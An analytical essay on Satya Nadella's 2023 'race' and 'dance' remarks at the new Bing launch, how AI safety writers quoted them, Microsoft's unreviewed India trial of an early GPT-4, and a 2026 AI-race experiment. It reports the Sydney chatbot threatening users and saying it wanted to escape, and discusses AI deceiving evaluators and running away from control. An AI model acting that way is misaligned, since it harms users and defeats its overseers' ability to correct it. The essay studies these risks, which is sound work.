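# Satya Nadella's "the race starts today" and its use as evidence of an AI race

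## What Nadella said on 7 February 2023

On 7 February 2023 Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, presented a version of the Bing search engine to a small room of reporters at the company's headquarters in Redmond, Washington. This version ran on a language model from OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. Nadella said on stage that a race was starting. The same day he told The Verge, a technology news site, that he wanted people to know "we made them dance", meaning Google. Writers on AI safety soon quoted both remarks, the first usually as "the race starts today", as evidence that AI companies were racing one another and that safety would suffer as a result.

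In that literature, "race dynamics" means that rivalry pushes developers to move faster than each would choose if the others held back. In a race to the bottom, each developer also cuts its spending on safety because its rivals do, even though all of them might prefer that nobody did. A company can hurry without cutting safety, and for reasons unrelated to a rival's pace. So it matters exactly what Nadella announced and what he thought the companies were competing for.

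### The launch

ChatGPT was ten weeks old. OpenAI had released it as an "early demo" (Goldman, 2023, *The 'Race Starts Today' in Search as Microsoft Reveals New OpenAI-Powered Bing*), and it had become a sensation. Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, had invested $1 billion in 2019 (O'Brien, 2023, *Microsoft CEO says it's important for AI to have 'human preferences'*). On 23 January 2023 it announced a much larger investment, which it described only as multiyear and multibillion-dollar. *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete* (Bove, 2023) put the new deal at $10 billion. In return, Microsoft supplied the computers on which OpenAI trained its models and could build those models into its own products.

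Microsoft was a distant second in search. Bove, citing the analytics firm StatCounter, put Google's share at around 93% and Bing's at slightly over 3%. GeekWire reported that search and news advertising had still brought Microsoft more than $12 billion in the previous twelve months, about 5% of its revenue. Google's search business took in $162 billion in 2022, more than 57% of the revenue of its parent company, Alphabet. Nadella came back to this imbalance in nearly every conversation that day.

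New Bing put search, browsing and chat in one place. According to Microsoft (2023), a user who typed a question got the usual links and, beside them, an answer that Bing had written from several web pages, with links to those pages. One sample question was whether a particular IKEA loveseat would fit into a 2019 Honda Odyssey. The user could refine the question in a chat window, and the chatbot could also draft an email, a travel itinerary or a trivia quiz. Microsoft said the underlying OpenAI model was more powerful than ChatGPT. The company combined it with current results from Bing's index and called the combination Prometheus.

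On launch day, anyone could try sample queries, a limited group got the full product, and everybody else could join a waiting list. Microsoft planned to reach millions of people within weeks. Google had announced its own chatbot, Bard, the day before.

### The wording of the race remark

Microsoft did not stream the event live. It posted a 55-minute recording the next day, according to Bowden's *You can now watch Microsoft's special AI event*. The company's event page, *Reinventing search with a new AI-powered Bing and Edge*, links to the video but gives no transcript. The wording in circulation therefore comes from journalists, whose versions do not all match.

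*New Bing, and an Interview with Kevin Scott and Sam Altman*, published the following day in the business newsletter Stratechery, contains the fullest version of Nadella's remarks. He said that people would soon do everything on a computer with the help of a conversational agent, a "co-pilot", and that Microsoft would begin with search, which he called the largest software category on the planet. He called it "a new day in search" and a new paradigm, and said "Rapid innovation is going to come." He then said the line that people remember, "a race starts today in terms of what you can expect", and went straight on to promise that Microsoft was going to move. He repeated that it would "move fast" and said it wanted to bring out new things every day. He ended with what he called most important, which was having "a lot of fun innovating again in search", because it was high time.

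GeekWire printed the same sentence, including "a race" and the ending about what you can expect. Platformer's *Microsoft kickstarts the AI arms race* ends the sentence after "The race starts today", while Stratechery includes the rest of the clause. The AFP news agency's report, as The Manila Times ran it, joins "a new day for search" to "The race starts today" with an ellipsis. In VentureBeat's version, Goldman began the quotation at "race" and left the preceding article outside the quotation marks, so the quoted wording fits either "a race" or "the race".

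Several people who heard the speech left the line about the race out of their accounts. Bloomberg's report, in Fortune (2023), includes only "high time". The live blogs written in the room, TechRadar's *Microsoft ChatGPT event recap* (2023) and Windows Central's *Microsoft AI Event LIVE Blog* (2023), mention the promise to move fast but not the race. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, paraphrased the passage to investors that afternoon as "have fun innovating at a fast pace in search", in Microsoft's *New AI-powered Bing and Edge Conference Call* (2023).

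The longer version, with "a race", is better supported. Two outlets printed the trailing clause, and a reporter on deadline is far more likely to drop a clumsy half-sentence than to make one up. The word "a" is less certain, since "a" and "the" are easy to confuse in quick speech, but both outlets printed "a".

The difference in wording changes the meaning somewhat. "The race starts today" implies a race that everyone already knows about, and a reader in 2023 would readily take it to mean the race to build the most capable AI. Platformer read it that way within a day, with "AI arms race" in its own headline. "A race … in terms of what you can expect" is narrower, because it tells the audience to expect better search products, sooner. The full sentence still supports the claim that Microsoft tied a promise of speed to competition, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that Nadella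 declared a race towards machines that outthink people.

The line looks prepared. CBS News' *Microsoft CEO says AI will create more jobs* shows that CBS recorded an interview with Nadella before the announcement, in which he had already called it "a new race" in the largest software category, "which is search". He used the phrase again in two interviews on the day of the announcement, and each time the race was about search.

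### "We made them dance"

In *Microsoft thinks AI can beat Google at search*, an interview for The Verge's podcast Decoder, Nilay Patel asked Nadella whether a head-on attack on Google's most important product would spoil a fairly calm few years between the two companies. Nadella said he had "the greatest of admirations" for Google and a lot of respect for its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and Pichai's team. "Today was a day where we brought some more competition to search", he said, adding that he had been at it for twenty years and had been waiting for it. He called Google "the 800-pound gorilla in this" and hoped that Microsoft's innovation would make Google "want to come out and show that they can dance". He added, "I want people to know that we made them dance", and said he thought that this would be "a great day".

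There is no real doubt about these words, because the printed interview matches a machine transcript of Patel's audio here. The transcript has errors elsewhere, such as "Dakota" for Decoder and "the new bank" for new Bing.

The dance remark is more telling about race dynamics than the race remark. Nadella promised in the race remark that Microsoft would move quickly, but in the dance remark he said that he wanted to make another company move and wanted the credit for it. It was also a launch-day boast, and Siegler, looking back in *Bing When You're Winning*, saw marketing and some hubris in Nadella's provocations that week. Earlier in the same interview, Nadella had used almost the same phrase, "what a great day it'll be", about a search market with more evenly spread shares, in which publishers would get traffic from several sources and advertisers would get better prices. He seems to have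 meant this ordinary argument for competition.

Nadella also saw a financial advantage in the race. He was delighted when Patel pointed out that answers from a large model cost more to compute than traditional search results. He said opportunities seldom come up where "you suddenly can start a new race" in which the challenger gains gross margin (revenue less the direct cost of providing the service) every day while someone else has to protect "every user and all the gross margin". He made the same point to Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal. In the longer quotation that Stratechery gives, he said he needed only "a few more users", while his competitor had to keep all of its users and all of its margin, and added, "I'm looking forward to that". Stern's article, which Gruber (2023) excerpted the same day, also quotes him as saying that "A new race is starting with a completely new platform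 technology".

On the investor call, Microsoft's executives valued each percentage point of the search advertising market at $2 billion in revenue. Keith Weiss, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, said OpenAI had cited a couple of cents per query and that the world made 10 billion queries a day. At two cents each, answering every query with a chatbot would cost about $200 million a day, and Google, with around nine-tenths of the market, would pay most of that. The real figure would be lower because, as Microsoft's staff had told reporters that morning, simple queries do not need the large model. Bing could pay the higher cost on far fewer queries and treat each new user as profit. Hood added that being the smaller player "does allow us to continue to innovate at a great pace".

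Nadella was describing an opportunity, and he was pleased about it. His words are therefore weak evidence that rivalry was forcing Microsoft to move faster than it wanted. They are rather better evidence that Microsoft intended to put pressure on Google.

Jon Fortt interviewed Nadella for CNBC straight after the presentation, raised the race remark and asked how long it would take to dethrone Google. In Fortt's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella on Why the AI Push is His Most Important*, Nadella replied that the priority was "not about dethroning anybody" and was more a matter of rethinking what search was meant to be, as Google had done in its early days. This reply deserves less weight because in his next answer he said that Google made more money on Windows than all of Microsoft did, and that this alone should give Microsoft the impetus "to really go after this". When Fortt asked whether he had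 been unhappy with how slowly Microsoft's AI research turned into products, he said "of course I want more pace".

### What he said about safety

The short quotations of the race remark leave out what Nadella said before it. He described a demonstration he had seen in Mumbai, in which an AI system helped a farmer in rural India to use a government programme. He said such things now had to grow in scale, but "with a real understanding that we can't break things", as TechRadar reported. He mentioned the AI principles that Microsoft had adopted in 2016, spoke of putting "a premium on human agency", and said that the company wanted AI more aligned with human values. He made the promise to move fast a few minutes later.

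Nadella gave Patel more detail about the engineering. He said that designers should keep a human in the loop, so that human judgement helps to train the model, and that developers must take care over the quality and origin of the training text. While the product runs, classifiers (smaller programs that label text) catch harmful or biased content, and the application around the model adds another safety net. He told Fortt that developers should not leave safety for later: "You think about it right when you're building the model."

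Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's work on responsible AI, told the audience in Redmond that her team had built a conversation simulator that automatically tested the chatbot by playing a hostile user. The team had also worked with linguists on how to classify the replies. The aim was to test and fix the chatbot in rapid cycles. According to Windows Central, Bird also admitted that there was more to do and that the model still made mistakes.

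Nadella also claimed that releasing AI is part of making it safe. O'Brien reported him saying that it is important to develop AI "with human preferences and societal norms" and that "you're not going to do that in a lab". He told CBS much the same. Futurism quotes him at greater length, saying that AI "has to get aligned with human preferences" and that the only way to perfect a new technology is to have it in the market with real human feedback. CBS News' *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella on challenging Google with the help of AI* quotes him more briefly, saying "We want to have all the safety", and then, "But we need it out there in the real world."

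If he was right about this, moving faster also improves safety, and a race in search does no obvious harm. The argument has some merit, because developers do learn from the public about faults that their own testers never thought to look for. But it does not settle how much testing should come first, or how many people should use the product while its makers are still learning. Planning to go from a limited preview to millions of users within weeks was quite bold on both counts. The belief is also very convenient for a company that wants to ship before its rival. Nobody can tell from his words alone whether the need for feedback or the wish to beat Google set the date.

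CBS also asked him about "runaway AI", meaning a system that escapes human control. Nadella said it would be "a real problem" if it happened, and that the way to deal with it "is to make sure it never runs away". That answer has almost no content, but he also offered a rule. *Microsoft's CEO says A.I. could help humanity create a 'utopia'* (Bove, 2023) gives a fuller account, in which he said that people should ask where the technology is used before they discuss alignment, and that the first uses should be ones in which humans "unambiguously, unquestionably, are in charge". A search engine that drafts an answer for a person to read fits this rule well enough, but the rule doesn't help when a chatbot insults or misleads the person reading. Some early users had roughly that experience within days of the launch with new Bing's chatbot, which Microsoft called Sydney internally. Nadella had promised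 CBS "many, many mechanisms" against biased or harmful output. When CBS News asked to test some of them, a Microsoft executive declined, saying this was "probably not the best thing" to do with the version in the demonstration.

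## How writers on AI safety used the remarks

Writers on AI safety began quoting Nadella the same week. Over the next few months they used his words to support three claims: that AI companies are racing, that their leaders do not take the danger seriously, and that racing makes products less safe. Any of these could be true without the others. The quotations are some evidence that companies are racing, but much weaker evidence for the other two claims.

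### The quotations in 2023

*Are we racing toward AI catastrophe?* (2023), an article on the news site Vox, opens by quoting the remark as "The race starts today, and we're going to move and move fast". This version runs two sentences together and drops "in terms of what you can expect". The article acknowledges that the setting was competition over search, and its writer does not care whether Microsoft takes users from Google ("Bing away"). The writer worries about the word "race" because people who work on AI strategy use it for contests between companies or countries with consequences far beyond market share.

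The article then explains how such a race could go wrong. Researchers who saw signs of deception in their own lab would be alarmed and stop. But a company in a winner-takes-all market thinks mainly about releasing its system before a competitor does, and each safety check could make it lose. The checks also get harder as systems improve. A parent who can always tell when a three-year-old is lying can ask whether he has misbehaved, but this fails with a teenager. Methods that work on weak AI may likewise fail on a system able to deceive its users. The argument does not depend on Nadella's remark, which mostly gives the article a reason to raise the subject.

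The same article quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI lab DeepMind, warning against moving fast and breaking things. The contrast is a little unfair to Nadella, who had told his audience minutes before the race remark that "we can't break things".

In March, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who founded the Center for Humane Technology, gave a talk called "The AI Dilemma". They compared AI to an aeroplane that companies were hurrying everyone aboard, although half of its engineers thought it had at least a 10% chance of crashing. Harris then said that Nadella himself described the pace of Microsoft's AI deployment as "frantic". That word comes from a different occasion than "the race starts today", and Harris gave no fuller quotation. Harris and Raskin wanted companies to slow the public release of large language models while research went on. Harris said that companies were caught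 in an arms race, "not because they want to be", and that none of them could stop it alone. Reluctance is a poor description of Nadella's attitude, since he had told interviewers in February that he was looking forward to the contest.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who leads the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticized Nadella in TIME on 29 March. An open letter published that day asked AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Yudkowsky thought this far too little, because he expects an AI much smarter than people, built under conditions like today's, to kill everyone on Earth. He wrote that Nadella had "publicly gloated" that new Bing would make Google "come out and show that they can dance", and quoted him saying "I want people to know that we made them dance". Yudkowsky commented, "This is not how the CEO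 of Microsoft talks in a sane world."

Yudkowsky quoted the words accurately but left out Nadella's admiration for Google, the "800-pound gorilla", and the opening "I hope that, with our innovation". This turned Nadella's hope that Google would respond into a boast that he would make it respond. The change is small, because Nadella did say he wanted the credit. Yudkowsky never explained that Nadella was talking about competition in search, although the mention of Bing is a fair hint. Yudkowsky took the remark as a sign of how far "we", not just Nadella, fall short of treating the problem as seriously as it needs, and argued that six months would not close the gap.

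*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, June 2023), a paper from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, quotes the remark as "A race starts today... we're going to move fast" under the heading "Economic Competition Undercuts Safety". It then says that Microsoft's chatbot threatened users "only weeks later", and cites an internal email in which a Microsoft executive urged speed. Next, it discusses three industrial disasters: the Ford Pinto, two crashes of a Boeing airliner, and the Bhopal gas leak.

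The *Overview* gives the wording as "A race", as the two fullest transcriptions do. It replaces "in terms of what you can expect" with an ellipsis and leaves out the mentions of search before and after the quoted passage. Hendrycks and colleagues say that Nadella was launching a search engine, so a careful reader can work out the context. But their paragraph begins with "a corporate AI race", which makes the shortened remark sound like a declaration of one.

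The phrase "only weeks later" is more misleading than the ellipsis. It suggests that the threats followed from the race Nadella announced, but Microsoft had already built the chatbot when he spoke on 7 February. Any fault in its training therefore predated the remark, which can at most be a sign of existing haste. The phrase also overstates the delay. 80,000 Hours' *What Bing’s chatbot can tell us about AI risk* reproduces a post of 16 February, nine days after the launch, in which the philosopher Seth Lazar showed the chatbot threatening him. If anything, the shorter interval helps the *Overview*'s case, because testers had a decent chance of finding a fault that users found in nine days.

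Papers from 2025 and 2026 that quote either remark are hard to find. Writers who want to quote a leader now have newer statements to use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on the systems that AI companies use internally before releasing them, cites a leaked memo by Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who wrote that "the final race to AGI is underfoot". AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as capable people. Brin's sentence is much better evidence of a race to powerful AI than Nadella's, because Brin says the race is to AGI and was writing in a private memo, where he had no customers to impress.

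### What each claim needs

Nadella's announcement of a race and his promise to move fast are good evidence that Microsoft meant to compete on speed. To show that more than one company is racing, a writer also needs evidence that a rival sped up in response, which Nadella's remarks do not provide. Race dynamics also require each company to prefer a slower pace if the other slowed down too, and Nadella gave no sign of that preference.

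Even if Nadella was only talking about search, competition for search users gave Microsoft and Google a reason to put their best models in front of the public and to pay for better ones. New Bing ran on one of the most capable models in the world, which Microsoft confirmed that March was GPT-4, the model that the open letter took as its limit. Platformer reported from the launch that Microsoft's Sarah Bird called it "the most exciting and powerful technology I have ever touched". The argument from search competition assumes that winning in search takes more capable models, sooner. That was plausible in early 2023, though Nadella talked more about profit margins than about capability.

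Yudkowsky's argument about seriousness depends on stronger premises. It assumes that New Bing is a step towards AI that could kill people, that Nadella is in a position to know this, and that anyone who took that danger seriously would be unable to joke about a rival on launch day. Readers who doubt Yudkowsky's forecast will hear ordinary business banter, so the quotation is unlikely to persuade anyone who is not already worried.

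There is still some reason to judge people by their offhand remarks. Nadella made the dance remark in conversation, and a boast can reveal priorities that a company's published principles do not. He was talking about a product that his own staff regarded as extraordinarily powerful, and the remark expressed no unease about releasing it to millions of people.

Nadella's considered answers, some of which he gave to TIME in May, are better evidence of what he thinks. Semuels (2023), in *Microsoft's CEO Responds to Concerns About AI*, brought up the open letter and Yudkowsky's essay and reported that Nadella "isn't worried". In the accompanying video, Nadella distinguished the harms of systems already in use from the problem of keeping any intelligent system under control and aligned with human values. He said that both needed robust discussion and that governments should ultimately decide. He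 was not persuaded by the objection that developers do not understand their own models, because people also deal with complexity they cannot fully explain in biology. He said that "now is the time to stop" did not seem "the right approach", and he argued that calls to halt amount to rejecting economic growth.

Semuels also reported that Microsoft and Google had lobbied to keep general-purpose AI of the kind behind ChatGPT outside the European Union's AI Act. Nadella said he was unfamiliar with what Microsoft might be doing in Europe, and he would not commit to any limits on military uses of AI. All this shows that he accepts that the control problem exists but does not see it as a reason to slow down. He plainly thinks the danger is far smaller than Yudkowsky does, but people can disagree about the size of a risk without being flippant about it, so "does not take the danger seriously" is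 too strong.

80,000 Hours, a careers advice nonprofit, treated the new Bing chatbot's behaviour as evidence that the race was heating up and that companies might release systems before they were ready. But it compared the episode to shipping a video game full of bugs, because the chatbot could be cruel but gave people little harmful information they could not easily find online. The writer's best guess was that companies have more reason to be careful as their systems become more dangerous, so even a careless attitude to new Bing might not carry over to those systems. This reasoning is sensible, but it depends on companies recognising a dangerous system when they have one. The writer acknowledged that somebody could build one by accident, but thought this unlikely to lead to a large catastrophe.

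The claim that racing makes products less safe has the most developed theory behind it, and Nadella's words add the least to it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes a race to the bottom in which one company spends less on safety, security and impact evaluation to develop faster. This improves its expected place in the race and worsens its rivals' places, which gives them a reason to cut spending too. In the extreme case, winning is barely worthwhile, even counting the reputation, talent and locked-in customers that come with being first. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that the companies may end up in roughly the same relative positions.

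New Bing is an example of a race compromising safety only if Microsoft tested it less because of competition with Google, and if the missing tests explain its threats. Nadella's remarks don't establish either. The 80,000 Hours article says "we don't really know" what went wrong. It lists pressure to ship before Google, poor communication between OpenAI and Microsoft, and complications from Microsoft's technical requirements as possible causes. Only the first is clearly an effect of racing. The writer thought the immediate fault was probably in the training that turns a language model into a polite assistant, for which Microsoft or OpenAI may have used too little human feedback or poor-quality feedback. Either haste or inexperience could have caused that.

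The historical cases in the *Overview* are stronger than its Microsoft example because they connect pressure to a particular defect. Ford planned to design and build the Pinto in only 25 months, with a petrol tank near the rear bumper that could explode in a collision, and a jury later found the company liable for deaths and injuries. Boeing, hurrying to match Airbus, added a new flight-control system without adequate testing or pilot training, and 346 people died in two crashes. For Microsoft, the *Overview* cites a speech, a later event and an email, but does not identify a test the company skipped. Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal neglected maintenance and training as profits fell. Competition can therefore make a product or a factory more dangerous through cost-cutting alone, and a promise to "move fast" is not evidence of cost-cutting.

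Better evidence was available in the spring of 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that, in a leaked recording, Microsoft executives told the company's AI ethics team that Nadella and other leaders were pressing to get OpenAI's technology into products as quickly as possible, and that calls to slow down were unwelcome. In the Vox article, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calls it "disappointing" that Google was "recalibrating" its concern for safety in response to ChatGPT. Altman's remark should be treated with some caution because he was criticising a competitor, but he was at least talking about a change in how much risk a company would accept.

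The general claim also has support that doesn't rely on Nadella's remarks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one participant named competitive dynamics as a major reason why chatbots tell users whatever will keep them talking. That is an opinion about causes, and *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) notes that in behavioural research, competition can make people take more risks, but the effect depends on the context.

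### Whether talk of a race encourages racing

Writers who repeat "the race starts today" as a warning may be helping to bring about what they fear. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2018 that the rhetoric of an AI race is dangerous in itself, because it can encourage the racing it describes. A leader who believes that rivals are racing has a reason to race too, and will tend to see time spent on safety as falling behind. On this view, Nadella's remark did some harm whatever he meant, and each shortened quotation adds a little more.

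The argument has since become more pressing in relations between governments. In April 2026, Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors wrote about technology companies as power brokers in the "AI race" between the United States and China. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite that paper when noting that many Americans already believe such a race is under way. They quote President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a congressional commission's 2024 call for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. They judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If they are right, the United States could provoke a race by acting on the belief that one is already under way.

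Some safety writers share the concern. In the essay that quotes the dance remark, Yudkowsky wants governments to make clear that "anyone talking of arms races is a fool". The Vox writer objected to "eager declarations that the race is on".

Nadella's words, however, probably mattered much less than the launch of new Bing. Google had its search business to protect, could see the product for itself, and had already announced Bard when he spoke. A boast from a rival's leader is more likely to change what governments do, because they have to guess at secret programmes, while companies selling to the public can watch one another's releases. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument therefore applies better to the US and Chinese governments in 2026 than to Microsoft and Google in 2023.

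Without the word "race", it would be hard to ask companies to agree to stop racing. Hendrycks and colleagues write about an AI race because they think failing to coordinate and stop such races would be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe, and Harris and Raskin wanted the companies to negotiate a slower pace together. Writers who use the word can still limit the harm by quoting Nadella's whole sentence and mentioning that it was about search.

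## What the companies did, and what experiments on racing show

### The race before the launch

Microsoft had been trying to catch up with Google in AI for more than three years when Nadella said that a race was starting. The clearest sign is an email that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, sent to Nadella and Bill Gates under the heading "thoughts on OpenAI". Silicon Republic's *Microsoft’s OpenAI focus stemmed from Google fears, email suggests* (2024) dates the email to June 2019, a few months before Microsoft first invested in OpenAI.

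Confino (2024), in *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*, quotes Scott, the CTO, admitting that he had been wrong to be "highly dismissive" of what the AI labs at Google and OpenAI were attempting. Those labs had built their own infrastructure for training language models, which Microsoft "couldn't easily replicate". Microsoft had needed about six months to train one of its models because its machines were inadequate. Scott was "very, very worried" about the gap between Google and Microsoft in model training, and thought Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning. Nadella copied in Amy Hood, the finance chief, and replied that this was "why I want us to do this".

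OODA Loop (2024) reported that the email became public at the end of April 2024 in the US Justice Department's antitrust case against Google. A private email is much better evidence of motive than a launch speech. A confidential memo to Microsoft's board supports the same reading. The memo emerged in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and, according to GeekWire, shows that fear of falling behind Google drove the investment.

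Nadella had expressed no such fear in his public remarks. Still, the email is evidence only about capability. Much of the text is redacted, and in the passages Confino quotes, Scott worries about computers and staff. He does not propose testing less or wish that everybody would slow down.

The public contest began later, when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By 6 January 2023, *OpenAI is reportedly raising funds at a $29 billion valuation* (Morris, 2023) had relayed reports that Microsoft might build ChatGPT into Bing. Google announced Bard on 6 February, Nadella spoke on 7 February, and Google opened Bard to the public in March. Nadella's speech therefore cannot have caused the Bard announcement. If any company prompted that announcement, it was probably OpenAI, although Google also had a month's notice of Microsoft's plans from the press.

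### Sydney

The new Bing chatbot began to misbehave in public as soon as Microsoft admitted people from the waiting list. On 15 February, eight days after the launch, the software developer Willison (2023) wrote in *Bing* that it might be among "the most hilariously inappropriate applications of AI" so far. His headline quoted the chatbot, "I will not harm you unless you harm me first". He also pointed out that Microsoft's launch demonstration had been full of errors. By then, users were collecting the chatbot's failures for further study, according to Fortune (2023).

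One conversation, with the New York Times technology columnist Kevin Roose, made the paper's front page. The chatbot told him that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape from the search engine, and that it was in love with him. It also claimed that he was "not happily married" (Fortune, 2023).

Microsoft explained that long conversations could confuse the model. It cut each conversation to five turns, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*, and limited users to 50 exchanges a day, according to gHacks' *Microsoft knew that AI would go crazy months ago*. The company did not slow the expansion, and on 22 February, fifteen days after the launch, it was bringing the chatbot to phones, as reported in the Associated Press' *Despite strange A.I. behavior and major fixes Microsoft is bringing its Bing* (2023).

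Outsiders offered several explanations. Willison suspected that much of the behaviour came from the prompt, the hidden instructions that a company puts before every conversation. A comment he posted on his blog blamed the chatbot's short memory, saying that after hours of talk it retains only the recent exchanges and starts to mirror the user. The 80,000 Hours writer suspected too little training on human feedback. These explanations can all be true, but they imply different things about haste. A company can rewrite a prompt or shorten conversations in an afternoon, while a badly trained model needs more training, which takes longer.

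Sydney's outbursts prove that the product was faulty, but not that rivalry with Google was the reason. Once he had access, Willison found a reason for the early launch that has little to do with rivals: the product was "really good".

### What Microsoft knew

Microsoft had warning of the problem. On 23 November 2022, a week before the release of ChatGPT, a user in India complained on a Microsoft forum about a rude new chat mode in Bing. Willison (2023), in *Items tagged bing*, found that the complaint described all the misbehaviour that became famous in February 2023. The chatbot had called the user "either ignorant or stubborn", refused feedback and said, "I am perfect and superior."

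This complaint is a problem for Microsoft's main defence of the launch. Yusuf Mehdi, the vice president in charge of consumer marketing, told Axios in February 2023, "You can’t build the perfect product in a lab", and said that the company had to get it out and test it with people. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes the remark. Nadella made the same argument at the launch, and it only works if the company acts on what the public test finds. The public test had found this fault eleven weeks before the launch, though it is possible that no one on the Bing team read the post.

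Microsoft did not at first mention the Indian trial. When reporters asked about it, the company said it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, using "earlier models", according to Semafor. This made the complaint seem outdated, because it appeared to be about an older system.

In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, gave a more damaging account. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before their first release. Microsoft said the board's procedures dated from 2021 and that GPT-4 had gone through them. Kokotajlo told Roose (2024) that Microsoft had tested a version of Bing in India in 2022 without the board's approval, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. He said the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then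 did nothing to stop a wider release.

Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied this. In the article as first published, which the NZ Herald also ran, he said the Indian tests had not used any OpenAI model and that a predecessor of the board had approved the first release of GPT-4 technology in early 2023. He retracted the denial after publication, telling Roose that "after more research" Microsoft had found that Bing ran "a small flight" (a trial on a limited number of users) with results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4. The board had not reviewed the trial beforehand but gave approval later.

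This is the strongest evidence of a safety lapse at Microsoft, because the company admitted it after first denying it. Shaw's quoted statement confirms the model and the missing review, but the charge that the board ignored reports of strange behaviour still rests on Kokotajlo's account, which partly repeated what others had told him. It is unclear whether the rude chatbot of 23 November was part of this trial or ran on one of the "earlier models".

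If the complaint did come from the GPT-4 trial, Microsoft bypassed the board before ChatGPT was public and before Google had announced anything, which makes it hard to blame the race with Google's chatbot. The older fear of Google in Scott's email could still explain the bypass, and so could ordinary carelessness about a small experiment.

A June 2023 Wall Street Journal report ties haste to Sydney more directly. Citing people familiar with the matter, it said that in the months before the launch OpenAI had advised Microsoft to integrate its technology into Bing more slowly. According to a summary of the report by HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency response centre, OpenAI warned of the dangers of rushing "without training it more". The Sentinel, an Indian newspaper, cited the same report as saying that OpenAI expected it to take time to reduce the inaccurate and strange answers. TheWrap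 stated its conclusion in its headline, *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)*.

If the Journal's sources were right, somebody identified the defect in advance, Microsoft went ahead anyway, and the defect appeared. That is close to the evidence the *Overview* from the Center for AI Safety needed but lacked. But the sources were anonymous, and after Sydney, people at OpenAI had good reason to want Microsoft blamed. OpenAI was not very patient either. William Saunders, a research engineer who left in 2024, complained to Roose about its habit of releasing things and fixing them afterwards.

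The Journal also reported that Microsoft employees worried about ChatGPT stealing the new Bing's "thunder". So part of the pressure on Microsoft may have come from its partner, OpenAI. Writers who describe a race between Microsoft and Google tend to miss this.

In the internal email that Hendrycks and colleagues cite, Microsoft executive Sam Schillace called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry about things that the company could fix later. This was a workable policy for a fault like Sydney's, since Microsoft limited the length of conversations within days. But the policy depends on knowing in advance which faults can be fixed later, and Schillace's phrase gives no way to tell.

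Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, defines ethics suppression as a state in which a company keeps its review bodies but they have little effect on decisions. The Indian trial, which a safety board approved after the event, fits this description well. Frimpong proposes that competition causes ethics suppression by leaving less time for review and by depriving reviewers of the power to escalate objections. The evidence for this cause is weaker, because the study compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, which all face fierce competition, and relies on governance documents, public statements and reports. Without a company that had no rivals for comparison, it is impossible to tell how much of the pattern is due to rivalry.

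### Google's response

An article on the website of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation in New York, says that ChatGPT "probably pushed others to deployment" and gives Bard as the example. Sarah Myers West, the institute's managing director, says in it that "the push to retain dominance" was producing "a race to the bottom", in which products appeared before anyone fully understood how they behaved or how people might misuse them.

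West is describing a leader defending its position, which was Google's situation in search. West's description and Altman's complaint that Google was "recalibrating" its concern for safety make a fair case that Google accepted more risk after ChatGPT than before. But both were giving opinions from outside Google, and neither names a check that Google dropped. Google left at least three weeks between announcing Bard and opening it to the public, whereas Microsoft gave some people full access on the day of its announcement. The timing is good evidence that Google reacted to a competitor, but poor evidence of how carefully it tested Bard in the meantime.

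### An experiment with volunteers

Unlike documents and incidents from real companies, an experiment can in principle show what would have happened without a rival, because the researcher decides what changes and keeps everything else the same. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tried this approach in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026). They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and matched them in pairs. Each player acted for a company in a technological race.

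In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately. A player who chose Unsafe against a Safe rival earned 2.4 units and the rival earned 0.6, while two Unsafe players earned 2 each and two Safe players earned 1 each. A game lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

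Players who chose Unsafe risked a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the game. Only players who won or tied could suffer one. The risk equalled the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers varied only this maximum.

In a game of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always choose Safe finish with 59 units each. Two who always choose Unsafe have 68 each before any setback, but with a maximum risk of 60% they keep only about 27 on average, so both would do better if both held back. Holding back is hard because one Unsafe round is enough to win the whole prize against a rival who always plays Safe, at a risk of about 7%. A player who stays Safe against a rival who always plays Unsafe loses the race and finishes with 5.4 units. With a maximum risk of 10%, two Unsafe players average 61 units,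 so they would no longer do better by both holding back.

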